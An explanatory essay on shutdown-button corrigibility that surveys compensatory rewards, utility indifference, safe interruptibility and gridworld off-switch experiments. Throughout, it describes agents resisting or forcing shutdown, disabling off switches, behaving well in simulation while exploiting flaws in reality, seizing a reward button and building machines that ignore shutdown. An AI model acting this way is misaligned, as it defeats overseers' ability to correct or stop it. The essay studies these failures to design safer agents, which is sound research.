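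The table shows the actual reward the agent can expect when the compensation equals the critic's estimate. It uses the earlier button example, where continuing is worth 100, someone will press the button with probability 0.1, and any interference reduces the reward by 1.

| Critic's estimate | Prediction error at the press | Leave the button alone | Block a press | Force a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
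| 80 | 0 | 98 | 99 | 79 |
| 100 | 0 | 100 | 99 | 99 |
| 120 | 0 | 102 | 99 | 119 |

An error of 20 in the critic's estimate gives the agent a reason to guard its button if the estimate is too low, or to press the button if it is too high. In this example, the agent gains by blocking the button once the estimate is more than 10 too low, and by forcing a press once it is more than about 1 too high. Both margins would be narrower if interfering lost the agent less reward. A learned critic's errors will often exceed these margins, especially in new situations.

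The agent also has a reason to look for situations that the critic overrates. It could start a project that resembles past successes and arrange for the button to be pressed when the critic's estimate is highest. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a disappointing result eventually corrects the overestimate. With the compensation, the agent can receive the estimated value as reward before the result arrives.

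Armstrong and O'Rourke's advice to calculate with the agent's own model works for an agent whose estimates all come from one model. A brain-like agent has a critic and a world model that learn separately and can disagree, and the compensation depends only on the critic.

### When to take the estimate

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) found a weakness that remains even when the estimate is correct. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a design in which an AI system tries to maximize a human's reward without being told exactly what that reward is. In Carey's small example games, programmers make a sign error in the system's reward function in 10 percent of cases. In half of those cases, the error leads the system to an outcome where the human loses 50 units of reward. This lowers the human's expected reward by 2.5, and since the human can never gain more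 than 2, the game has a negative expected value.

If the system always shuts down when told to, the expected value is positive again, at 0.9, as long as the system has to pass through a state where the human can give the order. A faulty system will avoid that state if it can. A large fixed reward for shutting down doesn't help, because a system without the fault then shuts down too and the human gains nothing.

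Carey then sets the compensation for shutdown equal to the reward the system expects once it reaches the button. If the detour would slightly lower the system's reward, the system goes to the button and accepts shutdown. If the detour would slightly raise its reward, the system takes the detour and the human suffers the loss. Carey considers a small gain as realistic as a small loss, since the system might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources.

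The laboratory agent would face the same choice. If it stays at the button, its prospects are worth 100 whether or not anyone presses the button. If moving to a building without a button is worth 100.1, the agent moves. The compensation doesn't prevent this because it only makes the two outcomes at the button equal, and the agent chooses whether to move before either occurs.

The module could instead give the agent the reward it would have received by avoiding shutdown, which here is 100.1. Carey objects that the agent is then exactly indifferent, so its choice is often undefined. Programmers could tell it to defer to the human whenever there is a tie. But every decision that affects the chance of shutdown would be a tie, so the agent would defer in all of them and lose the autonomy it was built for. Carey leaves the problem unresolved.

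In a brain-like agent, the critic's estimate may also change as a press approaches. The programmer gets up, crosses the room and reaches for the button, and the critic evaluates each of these moments. Let p be the probability that she presses it, and V the critic's estimate as she reaches out. A press pays V, and otherwise the agent continues with prospects of 100, so once the critic has finished learning,

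V = p × V + (1 − p) × 100

For any p below 1, the only solution is V = 100, so predicting the press does not reduce the compensation. If the press is certain, the equation becomes V = V, which any number satisfies, so the compensation depends on the critic's initial estimate. Armstrong's original version has a similar problem when the event is certain.

### Paying, skipping or editing

Programmers could change the learning rule to skip the step on which the button is pressed, instead of giving the agent a compensatory reward. The critic's estimate for the situation before the press then stays at 100, just as it does after a compensatory reward of 100. The programmers don't have to calculate the compensation, and the agent can't collect an inflated reward if the critic is wrong.

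Skipping prevents the critic from learning an aversion from the press itself, but an aversion can still come from foresight if the critic gives a low value to the thought of being switched off tonight.

Compensation has the same limitation before the first button press. An agent with a written utility function takes the compensation into account from the start, but a critic that has never been trained on compensation has no basis for predicting it. Unless the programmers also let the planner run the reward code on imagined futures, the agent could resist its first shutdown even though the compensation is already in its source code.

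Editing the critic would affect plans immediately. The programmers would set the value of being shut down equal to the value of continuing, for every plan the agent might consider. They would first have to find the concept of shutdown in a learned network that has almost no labels, and also related concepts such as a power cut or a programmer opening her laptop. The edit would also wear off as the critic kept learning, because a button press without compensation would still produce an error of −100 and lower the preceding value estimate by 10. The programmers would therefore have to combine the edit with compensation or skipping.

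### Time limits in ordinary training

Reinforcement learning programmers already use a similar correction for a reason unrelated to safety. They often stop a training run after a fixed number of steps and start another, so that the agent experiences a wider range of situations. If the learning rule treats this cutoff as a real ending, the critic learns that no reward follows, even though the task could have continued.

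Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, recommend two targets for the critic's estimate. At a real ending, such as a robot falling over, the target is the last reward, r. At a time limit, it is r + γV(s′), which adds the critic's discounted estimate of the rewards that would have followed. Using an estimate in place of rewards not yet observed is called "bootstrapping".

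Adding γV(s′) to the target at a cutoff changes the critic exactly as if the programmers had given the agent a compensating reward of γV(s′) and then marked the run as terminated. Pardo and colleagues note that the method is valid for any early termination that the environment does not cause, and a shutdown-button press seems to qualify.

In one of their experiments, an agent moves around a grid with two goals, one worth 50 and one worth 20. Each move costs 1, and a run lasts at most three steps. An agent that treats the time limit as a real ending learns to head for the nearest goal. With the corrected target, it learns to head for the goal worth 50 even when reaching it takes more than three steps. In another experiment, a simulated one-legged robot trained in runs of 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

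Pardo and colleagues also trained agents that knew how much time was left and treated the limit as the real end of the task. Near the end of a run, the one-legged robot threw itself forward to gain extra distance and fell over, because nothing after the limit counted. An uncompensated agent that expected a shutdown might likewise neglect anything that matters only after it. An agent with the corrected target behaves as if the run will continue.

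*Learning to Locomote* (2020) confirmed the benefit on simulated walking robots, especially on two that often reach the time limit, and noted that researchers often overlook this detail or leave it undocumented. The technique is therefore practical, but its success provides less evidence about shutdown because a clock stopped these runs and the robots could not influence it. An overestimate by the critic slowed their learning but could not give them an incentive to tamper with the clock. Pardo and colleagues warn that the method needs reliable predictions, which are even more important when an agent can influence its own shutdown.

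### When a constant changes the agent's attitude to shutdown

An agent whose task never ends behaves the same way if programmers add a constant to all its rewards, because every course of action gains equally. If the run can end, the constant can change the agent's behavior, because the agent stops receiving it when it stops running.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016, *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*) studied this effect in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a general learning agent that no real computer could run, and in a version of AIXI that knows its environment exactly. They define death as the point after which the agent makes no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent maximizing expected reward treats death the same as a permanent state with a reward of zero, even though nobody specified that reward.

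The range of the rewards therefore determines how an agent that knows its environment treats death. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, death is the worst outcome and the agent avoids any action certain to cause it. If all rewards are negative, death is the best outcome and the agent takes such an action as soon as one is available. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device, because the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so. They concede that a suicidal agent would also be dangerous.

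Suppose the laboratory agent has 100 steps ahead of it and earns a reward of 1 at each. Continuing is worth 100 and shutdown is worth 0. If a programmer subtracts 2 from the reward at each step, continuing is worth −100 and shutdown is still worth 0. The agent still ranks experiments of equal length the same way, but it now has a reason to seek shutdown.

The compensation can correct for this shift, but only after the critic has adjusted. Once the critic's estimate has fallen to −100, the module gives the agent a reward of −100 when someone presses the button, and the prediction error is −100 + 0 − (−100) = 0. On the day of the change, however, the critic still returns 100, so a press gives the agent a reward of 100 and also spares it 100 steps of negative reward, which makes shutdown worth 200 more than continuing.

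A programmer could easily make such a change without thinking about shutdown. *Reward Centering* (2024) recommends subtracting the average reward from each reward, because this makes learning faster and more robust in tasks that go on indefinitely. It warns that in tasks that end, the same subtraction may change the problem the agent is solving. A brain-like agent that works for years might seem to have an indefinite task, but its shutdown button means the task can end.

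### How the module would detect a press

The simplest detector is the wire from the button to the reward module. The programmers define its signal in their own code, so they don't have to find the concept of the button in a learned world model, which Holtman's critics doubted anyone could do. Carey also favours a small, simple shutdown module that engineers could verify rigorously and that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious errors. The programmers would still have to keep the agent from tampering with the wire, which is a separate problem.

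However, the wire carries no signal until someone presses the button, and the agent makes its plans before that. For the compensation to affect those plans, the module has to respond to the expectation of a press. An experiment on rats suggests that brains can do something similar.

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that a metal lever sliding out of the wall with a sound predicted a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. The water went straight into the rats' mouths through an implanted tube. A second lever predicted sugar water, and a third predicted nothing. The rats soon turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

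After at least 50 pairings of lever and salt, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that cause an intense appetite for salt, a state the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers again without any water. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, and sniffed and nibbled it, although salt at this strength had always disgusted them. Their behaviour towards the other two levers hardly changed. Several days later, when their sodium levels had recovered, the salt lever attracted them much less.

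A critic that learns only from prediction errors would have kept its low estimate for the lever until the rats tasted the salt in their new state and found it good. Robinson and Berridge explain the change with a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009). The formula adds the logarithm of a factor κ, which represents the body's current state, to the reward that the animal associates with the cue. In the state in which the rats learned about the lever, κ is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the learned value does not change. When the rats need salt, κ rises, and a value of, say, −3 can become +2 without any new learning.

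In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes explains the result in terms of his two subsystems. He thinks that, besides the critic, the brain has hundreds of narrower predictors for things such as imminent salt, pain or nausea, which send their output to the steering subsystem. The salt predictor responded to the lever in the same way before and after the injection, but the steering subsystem responded differently to the predictor's output because it has an innate rule that salt is good when the body lacks it.

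Brain recordings support the idea that the reward for the same event depends on the state of the body. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) reports that when rats tasted salt, activity fell below normal in their dopamine neurons, which many neuroscientists think carry the brain's prediction error. After the researchers depleted the rats' sodium, the same neurons responded more strongly to salt than they had to sugar. In *Rapidly decreasing phasic dopamine responses precede a hedonic switch during satiation*, Bazzino, Russchen and colleagues (2026) found that as rats recovered from a sodium shortage, the dopamine response dropped sharply just before they lost interest in salt.

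A programmer could imitate this arrangement, although nobody appears to have proposed it for a shutdown button. A narrow predictor would learn, from the wire and a series of drills, to recognize when a press was coming. Whenever the predictor was active, a rule in the reward module would replace the critic's low value for being shut down with the value of continuing. The agent would have to learn what a press looks like, but not that a press is harmless, and the programmers could change the rule at any time with immediate effect. This rule would be harder to write than the rats' rule about salt, which doesn't depend on how well the rest of their lives is going. The module would have to get the value of continuing from the critic, along with any errors in that value.

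Byrnes isn't certain of his explanation. The rats may once have eaten something a little salty while slightly short of salt, and the critic could have generalized from that experience. He considers this less likely, but if it is correct, the experiment is not evidence that a fixed rule can revalue a learned cue.

Other experiments suggest that the effect has a short range. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine describe hungry rats that learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food. When the rats were thirsty instead of hungry, they did not favour the lever unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes attributes the difference mainly to timing, since the salt arrived as the metal lever withdrew, after eight seconds, whereas these rats had to walk to a dispenser and open a flap. In a related study by Balleine, rats that had learned to press a food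 lever while hungry kept pressing it when full, but seldom opened the flap to get the food.

If a shutdown predictor worked like this, the module would correct the agent's attitude to a hand reaching for the button, but not to a shutdown planned for next month. Only the critic would evaluate a plan to prevent that later shutdown, and plans made well in advance are the most likely to succeed. Byrnes writes in a January 2026 update that some of these narrow predictors seem to reach further ahead in humans, since just the idea of a food that once made someone sick can make them nauseous. Programmers could try to give an artificial predictor a longer range, but it would then have to recognize a distant shutdown in an abstract plan, where the wire provides no immediate check on its predictions.

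## What learning does to indifference

An agent that works for years will go through many button presses while its critic keeps learning. Even if every press is brief and harmless, the agent may learn that some places, people or tasks tend to lead to interruptions and therefore to less reward.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) illustrates the problem with a warehouse robot. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside, which is the more important job. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human switches the robot off and carries it inside before it earns anything. A trip outside therefore brings 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay indoors. The human only wanted to keep the robot out of the rain, but the interruptions have changed the task it is learning.

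Armstrong's earlier compensatory rewards dealt with a single interruption. The 2016 paper examines whether some learning rules can handle repeated interruptions without any change to the reward.

### The definition of safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong first redefine interruption. In the warehouse, shutdown is an external event, but in their framework the button temporarily replaces the agent's own behaviour with a fixed "interruption policy", such as stopping all motion or stepping back from a cliff. The learning rule processes these actions as if the agent had chosen them.

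A function I determines in which situations an interruption should start, and a number θ between 0 and 1 limits how often it takes effect. The agent's actual behaviour is then a mixture:

θI × (interruption policy) + (1 − θI) × (the agent's own policy)

θ is not the probability that a human presses the button, but the probability that a press works. It has to start below 1, because an agent that people always interrupt in some situation never finds out where its own actions would have led. Over time θ rises towards 1.

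A learner is safely interruptible if its own policy still becomes optimal for the uninterrupted task. This must hold for any choice of when to interrupt and what to do during the interruption, given a suitable schedule for θ. The agent ends up acting as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, however often people have done so. Compensation has the same effect on an agent with a written utility function, but here the agent has to learn that behaviour.

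### Why Q-learning has the property and Sarsa lacks it

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning rules. Both estimate Q(s, a), the future reward from taking action a in situation s, and both move the estimate a little towards a target after each step. They differ only in the target:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (the highest Q-value available in the next situation).
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (the Q-value of the action the agent actually takes next).

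Sarsa is on-policy: it learns the value of what the agent actually does, including interruptions. Q-learning is off-policy: it learns the value of the best available behaviour, even while the agent is doing something else. Suppose the best next action is worth 10, and half the time an interruption forces an action worth 0. Q-learning always uses 10 in its target, while Sarsa uses 5 on average.

Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and give a two-state environment in which Sarsa is not. In the first state, the agent can either collect a reward of 0.9 and stay, or collect 1 and move to the second state. There it can collect 1 again, but an interruption forces it to take an action that earns 0. Each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Without interruptions, always collecting 1 is worth 2 and staying in the first state is worth 1.8. Once at least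 half of the interruptions take effect, moving to the second state is worth no more than 1.75, so a Sarsa agent learns to stay in the first state and is never interrupted.

Safe Sarsa corrects for interruptions with a small change to the update. When an interruption overrides the agent, Safe Sarsa calculates its target with an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one. It then learns the same values as an agent that nobody interrupts.

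These proofs require a finite number of situations, each of which the agent can reach from every other, so no mistake is permanent. The agent also has to try every action in every situation infinitely often, so θ can rise only slowly, for example as 1 − c/log(t), where t is the number of steps so far. If c is 1, about 7 percent of presses still fail after a million steps. That schedule covers the case of an operator who tries to interrupt at every step, so a real agent could probably obey more reliably.

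Orseau and Armstrong also prove a weaker version of the result for an ideal agent that no computer could run, which learns to act well in every computable deterministic world. They offer it as a counterexample to the view that a superintelligent agent must resist shutdown. They leave open whether the property extends to policy search, a family of methods that adjust behaviour without estimating values. They also leave open how to handle scheduled interruptions, such as an hour's pause at 2 a.m. every night, which the agent should prepare for. Throughout, they assume that the programmers have written a correct reward function.

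### The off switch in a gridworld

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested the prediction on two deep reinforcement learning agents. Each agent moves around a small grid, losing 1 point per step and gaining 50 for reaching a goal. The short route passes through a cell where the agent has a 50 percent chance of being interrupted and held until the run ends. A slightly longer route crosses a button that disables the interruption.

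After a million steps of training, the on-policy program, A2C, had learned to step on the button. The off-policy program, Rainbow, went straight towards the goal and did not avoid the interruptions, but only because the researchers had changed how it recorded them. When an interruption replaced the agent's move left with a move up against a wall, Rainbow recorded the action as "up" and learned from that. If it had recorded "left", it would have learned that moving left sometimes leaves it stuck, and so would have treated interruptions as part of how the grid works.

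A second grid shows a drawback of ignoring interruptions. The agent passes a flask of whisky worth 5 points, and drinking it makes 90 percent of the agent's later moves random. Rainbow drinks the whisky because it values its situation afterward as if it could still walk straight to the gold. When the researchers replaced Rainbow's update with a Sarsa update, it learned to avoid the flask.

Langlois and Everitt (2021) found in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* that whether a learner is on-policy or off-policy does not predict how it responds to an off switch. Leike and colleagues had attributed the earlier results to that difference. Langlois and Everitt compared two on-policy versions of Sarsa. "Virtual" Sarsa, which updates on the action its own policy would have taken next, as Safe Sarsa does, left the off switch alone. "Empirical" Sarsa, which updates on the action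 that really occurred, disabled it. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that earn the most reward, also disabled it.

In these tests, some algorithms left the off switch alone and others avoided the whisky, but none did both. A designer can get both behaviors only by deciding in advance which interventions to record as changes to the agent's action and which as events in the world.

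A learner that takes full account of interruptions may also learn to deceive. In another of Langlois and Everitt's environments, a supervisor runs the agent's policy in a simulation before letting it act in reality, and forces it to abort if it exploits a flaw in the reward. Evolution strategies found a policy that behaved well in the simulation and exploited the flaw in reality. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit it in both places, and the supervisor stopped them every time. These two algorithms earned less reward, but Langlois and Everitt consider them arguably preferable because their behaviour exposes the flaw.

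### Learning from someone else's interruptions

Two learners in a shared environment can undo the guarantee of safe interruptibility, even if each would be safely interruptible on its own. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Each car earns reward for arriving quickly and loses some for driving too close to the vehicle ahead. Adam, in the front car, sometimes takes over and brakes, but never when Bob's car is right behind him, for fear of a collision. Bob's car learns to tailgate because this keeps both cars moving. Adam's brake still works, but he is now afraid to use it when there is snow on the road.

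El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore use a different definition, which requires that the agents keep exploring and that interruptions do not affect what any agent learns from a given situation and set of actions. Q-learning meets this requirement if each agent observes what all the others do. If each agent sees only its own actions, Q-learning can fail the requirement even in a game with a single situation. El Mhamdi and colleagues fix this by giving the agents a signal that marks interruptions and discarding the affected steps. They prove that the remaining data follow the same probabilities as data from agents that nobody interrupts.

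The cancer laboratory would have the same difficulty if it used two agents. Compensation in the first agent's reward module prevents that agent from learning to avoid having its button pressed. But the second agent's results arrive late whenever someone switches off the first. The second agent's module does not compensate it for the delay, so it has a reason to keep the first agent running.

### Which learner the brain resembles

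If programmers copy the brain's learning rule, they also copy how it responds to interruptions. Neuroscientists have looked for that rule in the prediction errors that dopamine neurons seem to carry.

Morris, Nevet and colleagues (2006) recorded from dopamine neurons while monkeys chose between pictures. Each of four pictures led to a drink with a fixed probability of 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent. Niv, Daw and Dayan (2006), in *Choice values*, explain how the recordings can tell learning rules apart. Suppose a monkey sees the 25 and 75 percent pictures and is about to choose the worse one. Under Q-learning, the dopamine response should reflect the value of the better picture, 0.75. Under Sarsa, it should reflect the value of the chosen picture, 0.25. Under a textbook actor-critic, it should reflect the average over the monkey's usual choices, which is 0.625 if the monkey picks the better picture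 three times out of four.

The monkeys chose the worse picture surprisingly often, which made the comparison possible. Within 200 milliseconds of the pictures appearing, the dopamine response matched the value of the picture the monkey would pick seconds later, as Sarsa predicts. Niv and colleagues conclude that the data count against both Q-learning and the textbook actor-critic. The data may not count against Byrnes's version of actor-critic learning, because its critic evaluates thoughts, and the thought of reaching for the worse picture already includes the choice.

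A year later, Matthew Roesch, Donna Calu and Geoffrey Schoenbaum reported the opposite for rats choosing between rewards that differed in size or delay. The dopamine response reflected the better option, which suggests Q-learning. Bellot, Khamassi and colleagues (2013), in *Which Temporal Difference learning algorithm best reproduces dopamine activity*, simulated the competing rules on the rats' task and found that none fitted both the choices and the recordings. Rules tuned to match the rats' choices predicted that prediction errors would shrink much faster than the dopamine responses did. The value estimate fitted the activity better, but it could not explain why the neurons' activity dropped when an expected reward failed to arrive.

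Later work mostly supports Morris and colleagues. *Dopamine neurons learn relative chosen value from probabilistic rewards* reports that monkeys' dopamine responses came to reflect the chosen option after only about five choices. A review of monkey research, *Reward and value coding by dopamine neurons in non-human primates*, also concludes that dopamine responses during decisions reflect the value of the chosen option. A brain-scanning study, *Distinct prediction errors in mesostriatal circuits of the human brain*, found no significant trace of a Q-learning model's error signal in the dopamine-producing midbrain.

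On balance, this evidence points to an on-policy rule, which can teach an agent to avoid its button, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Niv and colleagues note that the monkeys in the 2006 study had practised for so long that they were no longer learning during the recordings. More importantly, nobody in these experiments overrode an animal's choice, so the animals always took the actions they intended. The recordings therefore cannot distinguish between the two versions of Sarsa that Langlois and Everitt compared, only one of which disables the off switch.

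*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* (Lindsey, Markowitz and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the case of an overridden agent. In its model, the striatum, a region beneath the cortex that helps select actions, receives a signal about which action the animal has just performed, even if another part of the brain initiated it. This would let the striatum learn off-policy, from actions it did not choose. The model predicts a dopamine signal that combines the usual reward error with an error about the action itself, and the researchers found a key sign of this in recordings of spontaneous behaviour. If the model is right, the brain has some of what it needs to distinguish its own choices from imposed ones.

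Programmers would not have to copy the brain exactly. But Q-learning needs the highest value among all available actions, and an agent that can invent new plans has no complete list of its actions. Compensation is another way to protect an on-policy critic from the effects of interruption.

### Repeated presses with compensation

The equation for a single approaching press also covers repeated ones. Suppose someone presses the button with probability p each time the agent is in a certain situation, and the module then pays V, the critic's estimate for that situation. Otherwise the agent receives r and moves on to a situation worth V′, so continuing is worth r + γV′. Once the critic has finished learning,

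V = (1 − p)(r + γV′) + pV

Subtracting pV from both sides and dividing by 1 − p leaves V = r + γV′, which does not depend on p, the probability of a press. If continuing is worth 100 and p is 0.2, the critic's estimate settles at 100. Without compensation it would settle at 0.8 × 100, or 80.

That loss of 20 is enough to change the agent's behaviour. If the agent could do similar work worth 90 in a building without a button, the uncompensated critic would value moving above staying, while the compensated critic would value staying more. The loss is also larger for longer projects. If a project has five stages, with a 20 percent chance of a press at each and all of the reward at the end, an uncompensated critic would value the start at about 33 instead of 100.

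Compensation slows learning. A press produces no prediction error, so the critic learns only from the fraction 1 − p of visits without a press. The table shows the effect with a learning rate of 0.1. Its last column is for a faulty module, discussed later, that overcompensates by 5 at every press.

| Probability of a press | Value without compensation | Value with exact compensation | Average visits needed to halve an error | Value if each press pays 5 too much |
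|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 7 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 100 | 8 | 101.25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 100 | 14 | 105 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 | 69 | 145 |

If p is 1, any estimate satisfies the equation, as with a single press that is certain to happen. Orseau and Armstrong had to keep θ below 1 for a similar reason. Neither method can teach an agent the value of continuing in a situation where it is always stopped.

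The calculation also assumes that the button press gives no information about how the run would have ended. Suppose one experiment in five has a fault that the programmer can see but the critic cannot. Faulty experiments would earn 0 and the others 100, so the average reward without interruptions would be 80. If the programmer stops exactly the faulty ones, the critic learns only from the successes and its estimate settles at 100. Skipping the interrupted steps leads to the same error, and Orseau and Armstrong warn in a footnote that removing interrupted histories from the training data is likely to introduce a bias.

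### When the payment is slightly wrong

The module might pay too much at every press, for example because the programmers forgot to subtract a reward of 5 for an orderly shutdown. If b is the excess, the critic settles at

V = r + γV′ + pb/(1 − p)

The excess compounds because the module calculates each payment from an estimate that earlier overpayments have raised. At p = 0.2 the estimate rises only to 101.25, but at p = 0.9 it rises to 145, and if every visit ends in a press, it grows without limit. A payment that is 5 too low lowers the estimate in the same way.

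The agent can also influence p. Once it learns that a press brings more reward than continuing, it has a reason to cause more presses, which raise the estimate and increase the reward for the next press.

Repeated presses can also keep an ordinary overestimate by the critic from being corrected, even if the module adds no excess. If the agent arranges for a press every time it reaches a situation the critic overrates, the uninterrupted runs that would have corrected the estimate no longer occur, and the error lasts as long as the agent keeps exploiting it.

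### How a button becomes something to want

An agent's desires depend both on how reward updates its critic and on which features of the situation the critic learns to associate with that reward. In *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes considers a plan that relies on this process. Programmers connect the reward function to a button on the wall, press it a few times, and then promise the agent more presses in exchange for work.

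Byrnes expects such an agent to want the button pressed, the way a person who has tried an addictive drug wants more of it. The agent has to experience presses itself, because hearing about the button would not change its critic. It should already understand the world well, and it needs to see the press, perhaps through a video feed, so that a recognizable event comes just before the reward. Any competing rewards, such as a bonus for satisfying curiosity, have to be weaker. Under these conditions a few presses should be enough, just as a person who has eaten one delicious meal at a restaurant can plan a return visit.

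Byrnes calls the plan terrible because a sufficiently capable agent would seize the button and remove anyone who might interfere. He also distinguishes wanting the button pressed from wanting reward itself, just as a hungry person wants food rather than a brainstem signal. One commenter doubts that the desire would stay so specific, since many addicts want to lose their craving or look for a stronger drug. Byrnes replies that an agent that keeps learning would try the alternatives, find them disappointing and return to the real button.

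A compensated shutdown button resembles a reward button in that it is a visible object, a person presses it, and a large reward follows at once. The two differ in the size of that reward relative to the critic's estimate. A reward button gives more than the critic predicted, so the critic raises its estimate for whatever preceded the press. Exact compensation matches the critic's estimate, so the agent learns nothing about the button from it. If the compensation is regularly too large, the agent learns to seek the press.

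The programmers could make the press harder to notice. Byrnes describes a related arrangement in which people pause the agent after it sends an email, score the email, and deliver the reward as the agent resumes, so the agent associates the reward with sending good emails. He still expects that agent to seek power by other means. Hiding the press of a shutdown button might keep the agent from craving it, but a capable agent would eventually work out that the button exists.

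### Learning about a shutdown that never ends

The module can issue the compensation and the critic can process it just before a permanent shutdown, but the agent will never use the updated critic. The compensation could affect a later agent if the programmers copied the critic into it. Any attitude the original agent has to permanent shutdown must come from its earlier experience of pauses and drills.

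Drills need a different payment from the real thing. Suppose a press pauses the agent for an hour, after which it resumes work with the same prospects, worth 100. If the module pays 100 as it would for a permanent shutdown, the prediction error is

δ = 100 + 100 − 100 = 100

If the agent resumes after a shutdown drill, it has received the value of its lost future and kept that future as well. A few such drills would teach it that a press of the shutdown button brings reward. Armstrong and O'Rourke's difference rule avoids this by subtracting the value of what follows the press, so the correct compensation for a pause that loses nothing is zero.

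With the correct compensating reward, however, the drills teach the agent only that pauses are harmless. The programmers could try to make a drill resemble a permanent shutdown by marking it as the end of a run and giving a reward of 100. The learning rule would then ignore everything after the pause, and the error would be zero. But the agent's world model would still record that work resumes after a press, and a planner that uses this record could expect both the compensating reward and the continued work.

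The agent may also be able to tell a drill from a real shutdown, since a programmer who opens her laptop to replace the agent's goals does not look like one who is testing the button. Even after a hundred drills, the agent still predicts less progress against cancer when it thinks of stopping for good. Byrnes gives a general reason for caution in *Reward button alignment*. The agent chooses a plan with the critic it has now, and the reward can correct the critic only after the agent has acted. It is hard to predict how a learned function will judge something outside its experience, and if the action is irreversible, correcting the critic afterward cannot undo it.

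The results on safe interruptibility do not fill this gap. They apply to temporary interruptions in worlds where the agent can return from any situation to any other, and an agent cannot return from a permanent shutdown.

### When to stop updating the agent's desires

If drills did give the agent an acceptable attitude to its shutdown button, the programmers would have to decide whether the critic should keep learning. Byrnes examines this choice in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. Updates to the critic adjust the agent's desires to fit the reward function. The programmers could slow or stop these updates, but the world model has to keep learning for the agent to be useful.

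If these updates continue, the agent's desires increasingly match the reward function, including its mistakes. This leads to specification gaming, in which an agent earns high reward in a way its designers did not intend. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent rewarded for positive human feedback gets that feedback by kidnapping people's families. With a compensated button, continued learning would lead the agent to find and seek out the situations in which the module gives too much reward.

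If the updates stop, the critic keeps whatever it has learned by then, including its errors. For example, an uncompensated button press during early testing might have left a slight aversion to the programmer that later experience would have removed. Byrnes connects this side of the dilemma with goal misgeneralization, in which learned motivations diverge from the reward function in situations unlike those in training. The outcome also becomes harder to predict, because it depends on which desires the agent happened to acquire first. An agent that foresees a change in its desires may block the updates itself.

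Byrnes doubts that programmers could keep the critic from learning loopholes by stopping its training early, as they often do with ordinary classifiers. This would work only if the critic learned the intended lesson before it found the loopholes, and the intended lesson need not come first. He thinks an agent would learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since other people's annoyance follows directly from getting caught. By the same reasoning, an agent under observation might learn to avoid visible interference with its button before it learned to leave the button alone.

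Byrnes finds more promise in stopping only some updates, an idea he models on human compassion. He suggests that the brain contains a learned detector for other people, which updates only when the senses pick up a real person, for example by face or voice. At other times the detector still responds to thoughts about people, but it doesn't learn. This would help explain why most people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends, even when they would gain by it and nobody would find out.

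A programmer could treat the shutdown predictor described earlier in the same way, although Byrnes does not propose this. The predictor would learn only during supervised drills, when the wire from the button confirms a press. The rest of the agent would keep learning, but daily work could not weaken the predictor's response to an approaching press.

The frozen part would still depend on concepts that change as the agent learns. Byrnes considers this the main danger of stopping updates. For example, if programmers make an agent want "human flourishing", new technology may create situations that fit some associations of the phrase and contradict others. The agent has only the pattern it learned to settle such cases, without the moral reactions a person could consult. One commenter was less worried and pointed out that language models already reason well about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases,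 using intuitions largely from human culture.

"Shutdown" is more concrete than "flourishing", and the wire gives it a fixed reference point while the agent runs on one machine. That reference point becomes less useful if the agent later runs as twelve copies in different buildings. The drills would not have settled whether switching off one copy counts as a shutdown, or whether replacing all twelve with a retrained version does.

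## Why the agent does not keep its button working

An agent that works for years will write software, build machines and perhaps run copies of itself. The 2015 analysis requires all of these to obey shutdown commands too. Utility indifference fails this requirement entirely, and the failure follows from the same theorem that shows the agent is indifferent to a button press.

### The construction site

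Soares and colleagues imagine an agent at the start of a construction project, about to write the software that will control all the heavy machinery. It could write the software so that the machines halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but it will not, because doing so would take a little extra time and computing power.

By Theorem 4, the agent ranks its first actions only by the normal utility they would bring if nobody pressed the button. Theorem 6 applies this to the machines. Suppose one action is better than another by ε under U<sub>N</sub>, but worse by δ under U<sub>S</sub> after a press. The agent chooses the action that is better under U<sub>N</sub>, however small ε is and however large δ is.

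Suppose making the machines obey the button lowers the project's value from 100 to 99.9. U<sub>S</sub> assigns 0 to a shutdown in which every machine stops and −1,000 to one in which the cranes keep swinging.

| | Machines obey the button | Machines ignore the button |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility without a press | 99.9 | 100 |
| Shutdown utility after a press | 0 | −1,000 |
| Compensation | 99.9 | 1,100 |
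| Total after a press | 99.9 | 100 |

Machines that ignore the button are worth 0.1 more to the agent whether or not anyone presses it. The compensation cancels the whole penalty, and would still do so if the programmers changed the penalty from −1,000 to −1,000,000.

Theorem 3 still holds after a press, so the agent stops the cranes if it can reach their controls. But before the press, it had no reason to make sure it could still reach them.

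### The minus sign

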